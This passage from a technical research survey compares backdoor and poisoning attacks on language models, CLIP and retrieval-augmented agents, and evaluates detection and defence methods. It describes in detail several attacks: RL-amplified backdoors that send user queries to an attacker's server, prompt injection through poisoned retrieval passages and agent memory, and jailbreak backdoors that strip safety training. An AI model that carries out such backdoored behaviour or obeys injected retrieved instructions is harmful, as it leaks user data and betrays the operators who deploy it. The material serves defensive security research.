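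Later training can make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues reported this for Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They poisoned the fine-tuning data with examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of their answers, too rarely for most tests to detect. The researchers then trained the models on clean data with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The rate rose to 40–98% on questions from that training and 13–30% on other question sets.

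The cause is that the attacker's server gives correct answers. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that one of four answers consults the server and is right, scoring 1, while the other three are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four were right, every advantage would be zero. The backdoor should therefore grow mainly on questions that the model finds hard. In the Qwen3-8B run, answers that used the server had a higher average advantage before their number began to climb.

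A trigger can confine the attack's effect to queries that contain it. Lai and colleagues chose a common instruction from multiple-choice tests as the trigger and poisoned only examples that contained it. On new questions with the instruction, Qwen3-8B's use of the server rose from about 1% to 30%. Without the instruction, it stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's use of the server reached 73% with the instruction and about 7% without it.

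The attack works only if the training environment allows internet access and the server stays reachable. In these tests, Lai and colleagues also gave the server the answers to every question, including those in the new question sets, to isolate the effect of the reward. The model must also consult the server occasionally before reinforcement learning starts, because training can only strengthen answers that the model produces. With the poison reduced to 2% of the fine-tuning data, the rate never rose. But the paper elsewhere gives the share as under 1% in all the experiments, so the minimum share needed is unclear.

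Reward may also explain why reinforcement learning had so little effect on the backdoor in the pretraining study. Running the attacker's script earned no reward, so training would not have strengthened that behaviour. The agent also had little occasion to run the script on the clean tasks and be penalised for it.

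## What does each approach cost, and what does it gain?

Few researchers have tried a learned trigger and a trained backdoor on the same task. Bai and colleagues came closest when they compared BadCLIP with BadEncoder, which retrains CLIP's image encoder. They used STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target and 16 labelled photographs per class. BadEncoder also needs unlabelled pictures, so they varied the number and source of these pictures.

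| Attack | Additional pictures | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83% | 99.96% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74% | 92.47% |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01% | 17.39% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 of house numbers | 91.33% | 11.45% |
| BadCLIP | None | 95.13% | 98.57% |

"None" means nothing beyond the 160 labelled photographs. BadEncoder clearly needs far more data in this test, and with 1,000 pictures it hardly works.

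Bai and colleagues also conclude that the pictures BadEncoder uses must resemble the victim's dataset, which is less certain. When Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP with pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no traffic signs, the backdoor still worked on traffic signs. Photographs of house numbers look alike, so a lack of variety could explain the 11.45% just as well.

In a second comparison, fine-tuning CLIP on poisoned data gave a clean accuracy of 58.40% and an attack success rate of 94.60%, while BadCLIP had a clean accuracy of 67.10% and an attack success rate of 98.75%. BadCLIP uses prompt learning, which raised accuracy on seen classes by about 11 points in the main experiments even without a backdoor. Much of the gap in clean accuracy may therefore come from prompt learning rather than from how the attacker planted the backdoor.

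Neither test shows whether learning a trigger works better than training the model. BadCLIP keeps CLIP frozen, but along with the trigger it trains the context generator that the victim will use. The attackers also have different access. BadEncoder's attacker publishes an encoder, and the backdoor has to keep working after the victim trains a classifier on top of it. BadCLIP's attacker runs the prompt-learning service and delivers a finished system, which the victim doesn't train further.

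An attacker who poisons CLIP's original training data needs even less control, since anyone can post captioned pictures online. In such an attack, Carlini and Terzis used 1,500 poisoned samples and reached an attack success rate (ASR) below 80%. Bai and colleagues consider a fair comparison with that attack infeasible. To isolate the effect of training, a test would have to give both attackers the same access, pictures and limit on how visible the trigger may be.

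### Planted passages against a trained retriever

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) compares two ways of making a system retrieve a malicious instruction whenever a user asks about a chosen topic. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds a few passages to the corpus that ChatGPT wrote to suit the topic. In the backdoor attack, the attacker supplies a dataset that pairs questions about the topic with one planted document, and the victim fine-tunes the retriever on that dataset.

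The table shows how often at least one poisoned document was among the top five results. The medical collection had 3,633 documents and HotpotQA had over five million.

| Topic and collection | Planted passages | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, medical | 86% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, HotpotQA | 61% | 99% |
| Nutrition, medical | 25% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 25% | 99% |

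Training helped the attack most with nutrition, a broad topic with no single keyword. Training can tie many differently worded questions to one document, while a passage alone can attract only questions that resemble its own wording. The victim would have had little reason for suspicion, because ordinary queries worked about as well after poisoned fine-tuning as after clean fine-tuning. On the medical collection, the top result was relevant for 48% of ordinary queries before fine-tuning, 52% after clean fine-tuning and 51% to 52% after poisoned fine-tuning.

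The trained retriever's advantage mostly carried over to the final answer. With Llama 3 and five retrieved documents, the full attack succeeded 25% to 86% of the time with planted passages and 96% to 100% with the trained retriever. Vicuna, which often did not follow the planted instruction, was an exception. When it received ten documents from the medical collection for questions about Alzheimer's disease, the attack succeeded 19% of the time with planted passages and 17% with the trained retriever.

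The corpus-poisoning attack used no optimisation, and its trigger was a topic rather than a learned pattern. The study therefore measures what training adds to an attack that relies on plausible writing. It does not measure how much training would add to an attack like AgentPoison, or to Phantom's optimised document.

### The costs side by side

The table below summarises the typical case for each approach. BadCLIP doesn't fit any column, because its attacker supplies both a learned trigger and a trained component.

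| | Learned trigger alone | Learned trigger with planted records | Model-training attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The victim's weights, a surrogate model or very many queries | The same for the encoder, plus a way to add records | A way to supply data, code or weights that the victim will use |
| Data | Often 25 to 1,000 ordinary inputs | A sample of ordinary queries and 1 to 20 records | From about 20 poisoned examples to half a million documents |
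| Computation | A search lasting from 500 steps to a day or more | A search over a few tokens | From minutes for a small adapter to a full training run |
| Choice of trigger | Mostly left to the search | Mostly left to the search | Almost free |
| Clean accuracy | Unchanged if ordinary inputs stay unaltered | Nearly unchanged | Usually close to normal, but the behaviour can spread to ordinary inputs |
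| Persistence | May end when the model changes | May end when the encoder changes or someone deletes the records | Lasts while the victim uses the model, unless later training removes it |
| New target | Another search | A new or edited record | Usually more training, and another adoption by the victim |

The approaches differ most clearly in the access they require, though learning a trigger now requires less than it did. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues object that AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can write directly to the memory database, whereas their own attacker only talks to the agent or leaves text where the agent will read it. An attacker may also sometimes be able to use a surrogate instead of the victim's encoder, since Chen and colleagues reported that triggers can transfer between encoders. Clop and Teglia, who see AgentPoison's need for the victim's encoder as a serious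 limit, incorrectly state that nobody had observed such transfer.

Learning a trigger doesn't always take less computation than training the model. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, planted a backdoor in Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning it on 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. This took under 26 minutes on one graphics card. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each trigger search on a frozen chat model, and some searches still failed. The hardware and goals differed, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but changing a small set of weights can be quick.

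An attacker who poisons a language model's training text only has to write and publish the documents. The developer pays for the training that creates the backdoor, which is extremely expensive when the model is trained from scratch.

### Behaviour without the trigger

A trained backdoor can change a model's behavior on inputs without the trigger in ways that a clean-accuracy score does not reflect. Kong and colleagues tested five earlier poisoning attacks meant to make a chat model answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. On Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, the attacked models answered 64% to 75% of harmful requests with the trigger and 66% to 73% without it. A model fine-tuned on clean data answered about 4%. The attacks had removed the model's safety training whether or not the trigger was present, so its owner could discover the problem with a single test that didn't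 use the trigger.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data largely stopped the attacked models from answering harmful requests without the trigger. Once refusals made up 10% of the data, the models answered at most 5% of these requests without the trigger and still answered 52% to 67% with it. The refusals probably serve the same purpose as the unmarked images in BadNets.

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) reports a milder version of the problem, in a Gemma-2B model backdoored to reveal retrieved documents. The researchers left out the trigger and tried three ordinary prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's task. On medical questions, these succeeded at most 1% of the time against the original model and 16% to 19% of the time against the backdoored one. The paper suggests that poisoning made the model more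 likely to repeat whatever it retrieves.

A trigger learned for a frozen model carries this risk only if the attack also affects ordinary inputs, as AnyDoor's perturbation and badly placed poisoned records do.

### Who puts the trigger in the query?

A learned trigger does nothing until it reaches the victim's input, and it is often a pattern that no user would produce. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026) lists the need for a trigger in the input among "idealized" test conditions. Other conditions are collections that contain a single malicious text, and users who ask the assistant to act on their latest email just after the attacker has sent one. Chang, Bao and colleagues argue that such tests show what happens once a system has retrieved malicious text, but not whether it would retrieve the text in normal use.

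They propose optimising the planted text for a question that the user is likely to ask. If $q$ is the expected question, $d$ the malicious text and $x$ a short prefix, the attacker looks for an $x$ that maximises

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\|\,d)\big),$$

where $x\,\|\,d$ is the prefix followed by the text. The search needs only the embeddings that a commercial service returns, and it can cost as little as $0.21 per question. Across 11 collections and eight encoders, systems retrieved the optimised text for nearly every target question, and never retrieved the same kind of text without a prefix. In one test, a single planted email led a group of agents running on GPT-4o to leak login keys in about 80% of trials. Clop and Teglia's unoptimised passages did better than Chang and colleagues' because they discussed the right topic.

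This is poisoning but not a backdoor in the sense used here, because the query contains no trigger. The attacker doesn't have to get a trigger into the query, but must predict the question instead. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* criticises attacks that depend on particular queries because the attacker would have to watch conversations, write the malicious text and insert it in real time. An operator could block that simply by freezing the collection. The criticism seems too strong for predictable questions, such as how to claim travel expenses, but it is fair for unusual ones. A learned trigger is designed for cases where the attacker can't predict the question but can get a few words into it.

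In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues give the main reply to the objection, which is that the trigger can come from a web page, shared document or email that the agent reads. In *AIP*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues agree that attackers often can't alter a user's query, and suggest using instructional prompts instead, which are ready-made instructions that people copy from public sources and rarely check.

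Whether outside content can set off the attack depends on which text the agent uses to search its memory. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains the trigger. If the agent searches with only the user's request, the trigger can't affect what it retrieves. If the search also includes the page's text, the trigger is a few words among hundreds and may shift the query's embedding much less than it would in a short question. The case for outside content setting off the attack is strongest for the web agents in MemVenom's tests, which use a screenshot of the current page as the query, so anyone who can place a pattern on the page can also place it in the query.

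An attacker who can write on a page that the agent reads could use a simpler attack and put the harmful instruction there directly, without planting a record or learning a trigger. The two-step attack makes more sense when the attacker can add only a few words to the page or wants one planted record to work across many pages, but it requires two successful placements instead of one.

The attacker may also be the one who enters the trigger. This can be useful against an agent that can act on other people's data. Clop and Teglia see little point in it for a chatbot whose answer only the attacker reads, because attackers gain nothing by misleading themselves, but they acknowledge that agents are different and propose them for future study. Wang and colleagues give the example of workplace assistants that serve a whole team from one shared memory. Any team member, or anyone using a stolen account,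 could plant a record that affects the others.

Most attacks on retrieval systems start with planted content. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. The attacker adds content before retrieval in 42 of them, and starts by altering the query, the ranking or the retriever in only five. The 42 include AgentPoison, which also needs a trigger in the query, so the count doesn't show how many attacks need both.

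An attacker who trains the model can avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that users already produce, such as a topic or a company's name. Chaudhari and colleagues get a similar benefit without training the model, but only for phrases that the retriever happens to separate well from other text. Being able to choose the trigger therefore helps most when the attacker has no control over the input.

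### Model updates and new targets

A learned trigger is fitted to one set of weights. Let $z_y(x;w)$ be the score that a classifier with weights $w$ gives to class $y$. The trigger works on an input $x$ when the margin

$$m_w(x)=z_{y^*}(x\oplus t;\,w)-\max_{y\neq y^*}z_y(x\oplus t;\,w)$$

is above zero. If the owner changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the margin changes by roughly $\nabla_w m_w(x)\cdot\Delta w$. The owner's training data contains no triggered inputs, so nothing in the update keeps the margin positive. A trigger that only just worked before the update can easily stop working.

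The same formula applies to a trained backdoor, but an attacker who trains the model can use the weights as well as the trigger to create a large margin in advance. However, the backdoor works only while the victim uses those weights. Switching to an unrelated clean model removes it, whereas a learned trigger might transfer to the new model.

Almost no one has tested whether learned triggers still work after a routine model update. The closest evidence is that Phantom's document usually failed when the retriever was changed from Contriever to Contriever-MS. Further training on clean data removed the trained backdoors of Kandpal and colleagues but strengthened those of Lai and colleagues. After an update, an attacker with access to the new weights can run the trigger search again, but an attacker whose trained backdoor was removed must persuade the victim to adopt another poisoned model or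 dataset.

Learned triggers also make it easier to change the target. AnyDoor's attacker can run a new search and replace the perturbation. AgentPoison may not need a new search, because its two geometric losses depend only on the keys of the stored records. The attacker could keep the trigger and the keys and change only the stored action. A trained backdoor usually has to be retrained, although DT-IBA can make a new trigger for each person it impersonates.

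### Attacks that combine a learned trigger with training

An attacker with both kinds of access can optimise the trigger and the weights together. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this as a trade between two costs. Changing the input makes the attack more visible, and changing the weights causes errors on other inputs. With the notation from earlier sections, their objective for a backdoor is

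$$\min_{t,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_w(x\oplus t),y^*)\big]+\lambda\,\rho(t)+\nu\,S(w),$$

where $S(w)$ measures the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs. The method alternates between improving the trigger with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the trigger fixed.

The two changes reinforce each other, as a simplified geometric picture explains. Suppose the attacker wants one input to cross the boundary between two classes. Changing the weights alone pushes a bulge in the boundary out to that input, and any other input inside the bulge changes class too. If the bulge is a shallow cap of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, its volume is roughly proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$, where $h$ is its height. Moving the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary reduces the height to $(1-z)h$, and so multiplies the volume by about

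$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

With 50 dimensions and $z=0.1$, this is about 0.07, so a tenth of the full change to the input would remove about 93% of the side effects. Real boundaries aren't spheres, but the measured effect was also large. On traffic signs, allowing a twentieth of the full input change cut the errors on other inputs by more than 48 percentage points of their original level.

Pang and colleagues found a similar effect on images of skin lesions. They limited the cost of changing the input and the cost of changing the weights, each to a fifth of what an attack using that method alone would need. The model's average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when they changed only the input, 0.4 when they changed only the weights, and over 0.8 when they changed both.

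Those experiments made a separate perturbation for each image. Pang and colleagues instead used one reusable trigger, improving on an earlier attack called TrojanNN. TrojanNN optimises a trigger and then trains the model on it, but the neurons that respond to the trigger can drift during training, so the trigger may fit the finished model poorly. The improved attack alternates between optimising the trigger and training the model. In the examples they give, this raised the attack success rate by up to 39 percentage points on traffic signs and 36 on CIFAR-10, with the trigger's size and transparency held equal.

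They also measured what happens when the owner retrains a poisoned model on perturbed images with the correct labels. On the skin images, new perturbations computed for the retrained model succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the old jointly optimised images succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even with a perturbation limit 30 times smaller. The poisoned weights evidently kept much of their effect after retraining. These results don't show how well a reusable trigger would work after an ordinary update, because each perturbation was made for one image and the retraining was a deliberate defence.

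Kong and colleagues first searched for a trigger that made a frozen Llama-3-8B more likely to begin its answer cooperatively, then used it in poisoned fine-tuning data made up of harmless questions and answers. Across four chat models, GPT-4o judged that the attack succeeded on 73% to 79% of harmful requests with the trigger, and that the models complied with 3% to 12% without it. On all four, combining a learned trigger with fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning with a random trigger or using a learned trigger without fine-tuning.

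The trigger was learned on Llama-3-8B alone, yet it also helped on the three other models. Meade and colleagues had found that triggers for frozen chat models often fail to transfer. Fine-tuning probably makes transfer easier, because the trigger only has to move the new model slightly toward the intended behavior, and training can then strengthen the effect.

The order can also be reversed. In *Under the Skin*, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues start with a model that already has a text backdoor and learn a picture that sets it off. The attacker need not have planted the backdoor, but must know its original trigger and have the model's weights. They prepared 13 models with 16 combinations of trigger and harmful behaviour, and scored each picture attack by

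$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{picture}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{text}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

whenever the picture raised the ASR. A score of 1 means that the picture worked as well as the original text trigger. Most scores were above zero, and several were above 1.

These scores probably overstate what an attacker could do with a real picture. In the larger tests, the researchers seem to have put the trigger's vectors directly into the model's internal representation of the picture. This shows that the language model will respond to the vectors there, but an attacker must also find pixels that produce them. Wang and colleagues searched for such pixels on eight models, and their method succeeded with most of the photographs on only two of those models.

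## How can each kind of attack be detected or stopped?

A defender can detect an attack only where it leaves evidence. An attack that trains the model leaves evidence in the weights, BadCLIP in the context generator that the attacker supplies, and AgentPoison in the stored records. A trigger learned for an unmodified classifier leaves no evidence until someone puts it in an input. Checking only one of these places therefore misses some attacks entirely.

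### Comparing the weights with a clean model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a language model's trigger without running the model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from, and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. One clean model serves as the reference, and the others show how much clean models normally differ.

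The method starts from the idea that a model trained to watch for a word must have changed the matrices that read that word. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. Let $x_l(k)$ be the vector that represents token $k$ when it enters layer $l$ of the base model. For the set $\mathcal{M}_l$ of matrices that read the token there, the auditor computes

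$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\big\|,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

The first quantity measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. The second, $z$, compares that change with the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ of the same measurement between pairs of clean models. The auditor ranks tokens by their highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the highest-ranked token that looks like a word or part of one.

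The comparison with clean models is essential because any two fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The standardised score identified the trigger in all three test backdoors, and the raw score in none.

Khilar's backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a two-word phrase came first, which made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the token with the highest score was part of the trigger. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so lucky guesses can't explain this. The same score can also be used to check whether a model has a backdoor. After a correction for differences in training scale, it flagged none of six clean models and detected every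 backdoored model in that test.

The method failed against two kinds of attacker who planned for it. It identified the trigger in none of 16 models in one test and none of eight in another. In the second test, the backdoors still worked every time. The largest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on the much larger models people use. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, which separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

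Finding the trigger this way doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every matrix the method had examined to its original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Internal features that backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors change a model in similar ways. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and measured the average change in each feature $i$:

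$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p)-z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\big].$$

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three different backdoors. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it demand a password, and the third made it print a fixed slogan.

The shared features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature cut the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge film reviews and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice to users in a certain country. Amplifying another feature made the model misjudge reviews on 89% of prompts without the trigger. But for a backdoor that the researchers had made by editing weights directly, suppressing any one feature cut the ASR by at most 42%.

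These features were less useful for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones on one backdoor, then tested it unchanged on the others. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across six models from three families, the classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Even at 0.81, a random clean prompt would score higher than a random triggered one about a fifth of the time. On Qwen3-32B, two simpler methods did slightly better.

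The features may be more useful to an owner who has to fine-tune a model on untrusted data. Suppressing the shared features during poisoned fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B reduced the attack success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%, but only reduced the rate for the unsafe-advice backdoor in Gemma-3-4B from 32% to 29%.

Neither comparison can find a trigger that was learned without changing the model's weights. Subtracting the model's weights from those of an identical copy gives zero for every token, and running both copies on the same prompt gives zero difference for every feature. If the reference is a clean fine-tuned model, the difference reflects only how that reference was trained, so Khilar excludes any matrix that the suspect's fine-tuning left unchanged. If the owner has fine-tuned the model for honest reasons, its weights do differ from the base model's, but the differences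 come from that training, not from a trigger that someone learned later.

### Trigger inversion and BadCLIP

BadCLIP's backdoor sits in a newly trained component, so there may be no clean version to compare it with. An auditor can still examine how the whole system behaves, for example through trigger inversion. For each class, the auditor searches for a pattern that forces inputs into that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor.

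Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, searches for a patch and penalises the size of its mask, which suits small triggers like the BadNets square. When Xu, Ersoy and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it detected 93 of 100 models with such triggers and cleared all 50 clean ones. It detected none of 15 models whose trigger covered the whole image and changed from one image to the next. The researchers' own method, which starts from a universal perturbation instead of a random pattern, detected all 15.

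BadCLIP's faint trigger also covers the whole image. Jindal and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ten systems with BadCLIP's backdoor. It identified the target class in only one and wrongly flagged 30 other classes. Across four kinds of attack, Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing at telling backdoored systems from clean ones (AUROC 0.495).

Their own detector, CLIP-Inspector, drops the preference for small patches and limits how much any pixel can change. If $\ell_c(x)$ is the similarity between picture $x$ and the caption of class $c$, it solves

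$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

For each class $c$, the defense searches for a trigger that raises the score of $c$ above that of every other class on a set $D$ of unrelated photographs. It then gives each class a suspicion score, which is high if the search found the trigger easily and the trigger works on many new pictures.

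CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 systems correctly. It detected 38 of the 40 backdoored systems, identifying the right target class in 37, and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. All three mistakes were on datasets whose classes CLIP distinguishes poorly: aircraft models, textures and satellite images. In a further test against the BadCLIP variant that responds only to the exact trigger, Jindal and colleagues count eight of ten systems as detected. They dismiss one result because the recovered trigger worked less than half the time, but the same was true of a system they count as detected, so a consistent count would be seven.

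An auditor also needs the following:

- **The system's weights.** The search uses gradients, so access to the system's answers isn't enough.
- **A list of classes that includes the target.** The tests used at most 50 candidate labels per system and always included the real target. Scanning 50 takes up to an hour on one graphics card, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take about 20 hours.
- **About 1,000 varied photographs.** With 100, the average ASR of the recovered triggers fell from 95% to 60%.
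- **A trigger that a change to the pixels can imitate.** The researchers haven't tested triggers such as a particular kind of object in the scene.

A recovered trigger can also help repair the system. Jindal and colleagues added it to labelled pictures and fine-tuned the system to give the correct answers. The average ASR of the attackers' real triggers fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone left the ASR at 64.6%.

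### Why a clean model can set off an alarm

Trigger inversion solves the same problem as trigger learning. The search doesn't depend on whether anyone tampered with the model, so it can find a strong universal perturbation in a clean one. Neural Cleanse found a trigger with an ASR of 99.6% in a clean CLIP system, about as high as in the backdoored ones. Tao and colleagues had also found at least one working trigger in each of 56 ordinary models.

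Detectors therefore usually rely on how much a trigger has to change the image. On CIFAR-10, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues found that the triggers recovered by three methods had an average size of 49 to 55 in clean models and 9 to 12 in backdoored ones. In the CLIP systems trained on Caltech101, Neural Cleanse's mask totalled about 9,900 in the clean system, 3,800 with BadCLIP and 600 with Blended, which uses a visible noise pattern. By this measure, a model with a subtle backdoor can be much closer to a clean model than one with an obvious backdoor.

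Some classes are also easy to imitate. A search for an "airplane" trigger may find something like a wing, which is a real feature of airplanes. If that feature is about as small as the planted trigger, the auditor may flag the wrong class or miss the backdoor. A clean model can also appear to have a backdoor if one class is unusually easy to imitate.

The threshold matters too. CLIP-Inspector's written rule flags a system if its most suspicious class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. If 50 class scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would pass that threshold in about

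$$1-0.977^{50}\approx 69\%$$

of clean systems. The measured rate was one in ten, perhaps because Jindal and colleagues also ignored recovered triggers that worked less than half the time. With only ten clean systems in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 delivered systems have a backdoor. A detector that catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean systems would flag nine or ten of the backdoored systems and 99 of the clean ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

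A false alarm in this sense may still reveal a real weakness. If a small, faint pattern can force a clean classifier to choose one class, an attacker can use it, and the owner may want to retrain the model. But the alarm isn't evidence that the supplier planted anything. To judge whether the supplier did, the auditor should run the same search on several clean systems built in the same way and check whether the suspect system's result is unusual.

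### Filtering and rewriting queries

When the attacker hasn't changed the model, the defender can check or rewrite its input. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. This catches gibberish, but AgentPoison's search uses a coherence loss that measures nearly the same thing, so it favours triggers that would pass the filter. Query rephrasing uses a language model to rewrite each query, which is meant to remove the trigger while keeping the meaning.

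Chen and colleagues tested both defences in 2024. The table shows end-to-end success rates and includes GCG for comparison because it isn't designed to produce natural text. The success rates without a defence are averages over four combinations of language model and retriever.

| Attack and agent | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | 57.5% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
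| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 68.5% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| GCG, driving | 38.9% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| GCG, StrategyQA | 47.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

Both defences reduced AgentPoison's success by only 6 to 10 percentage points. The comparison is approximate because the paper doesn't identify the models and retrievers used in the defended tests. On StrategyQA, rephrasing appeared to raise retrieval success from an average of 64% to 94%, which suggests the settings differed.

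Chen and colleagues conclude that AgentPoison withstands both defences, but their main comparison leaves out the medical-records agent. Rephrasing cut end-to-end attack success on that agent to 17.0%, compared with an undefended average of 61.6%. The agent's trigger had only two tokens, while the others had five or six, so rephrasing may have removed it more easily.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested seven defences in 2025 against their version of AgentPoison, which makes a question-answering system refuse to answer. The first two columns below show the results on Natural Questions. The last column shows correct answers under Phantom, an attack that never succeeded in this test even without a defence, so that column gives a rough idea of how much each defence interferes with ordinary answers.

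| Defence | AgentPoison's ASR | Correct answers under AgentPoison | Correct answers under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Rephrasing | 48% | 44% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Norm filter | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| RobustRAG | 49% | 40% | 84% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 67% | 95% |
| InstructRAG | 4% | 71% | 98% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 67% | 82% |

Here the perplexity filter checks the knowledge base for poisoned texts, but it did nothing to stop the attack. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the language model uses retrieved texts, were very effective and had few drawbacks. TrustRAG, which combines such changes with filtering, reduced the attack success rate slightly further but gave fewer correct answers under Phantom.

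InstructRAG and AstuteRAG may not work as well against attacks with other goals. Seven attacks without a trigger tried to make the system give a particular false answer. They succeeded 36% to 62% of the time against InstructRAG, 33% to 69% against AstuteRAG, and 3% to 6% against TrustRAG. It is probably easier to stop a system from refusing to answer than to stop it from repeating a plausible falsehood. None of these figures measures how well the defences would protect an agent that can delete records.

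### Checking stored records

An agent can also check each new record before it stores it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in a July 2026 benchmark that shares the name *MemPoison* with Wang and colleagues' attack. Their 1,227 cases cover three kinds of corruption:

- a direct record states something false or harmful outright;
- a split attack spreads the harmful content over several records that look harmless separately;
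- a dormant record does nothing until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

The table shows how often the agent then behaved as the attacker wanted, averaged over ten language models.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
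| Language model as judge before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check nearly stopped direct corruption. It also cut the success rate of dormant records by almost two-thirds, but they still worked more than a quarter of the time. Dormant records are hard to detect before storage because each one is checked on its own, when it may look like an ordinary instruction, and its effect depends on a situation that hasn't happened yet. The combined defence worked best against all three kinds of corruption, with little loss of clean accuracy.

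A standard perplexity filter also worked poorly here. It lowered clean accuracy to 61.3% and reduced the overall corruption rate only to 58.6%, from 62.6% without a defence. A version the researchers adapted to this task did much better, with a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a corruption rate of 30.5%.

Gao, Xia and colleagues' dormant records respond to natural situations, so the results don't show how well the checks would work against a learned trigger. An optimised string might make a record look odd. But a check for false or contradictory content would find little in the poisoned records for AgentPoison's driving agent, because they were genuine cases with the correct action. AgentPoison's attacker also writes directly to the memory, so a check on conversations can't stop those records.

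The defender can also check records at retrieval. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most influence the answer. TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents. On three of the language models tested, it detected about 88% of attacks at a balanced setting.

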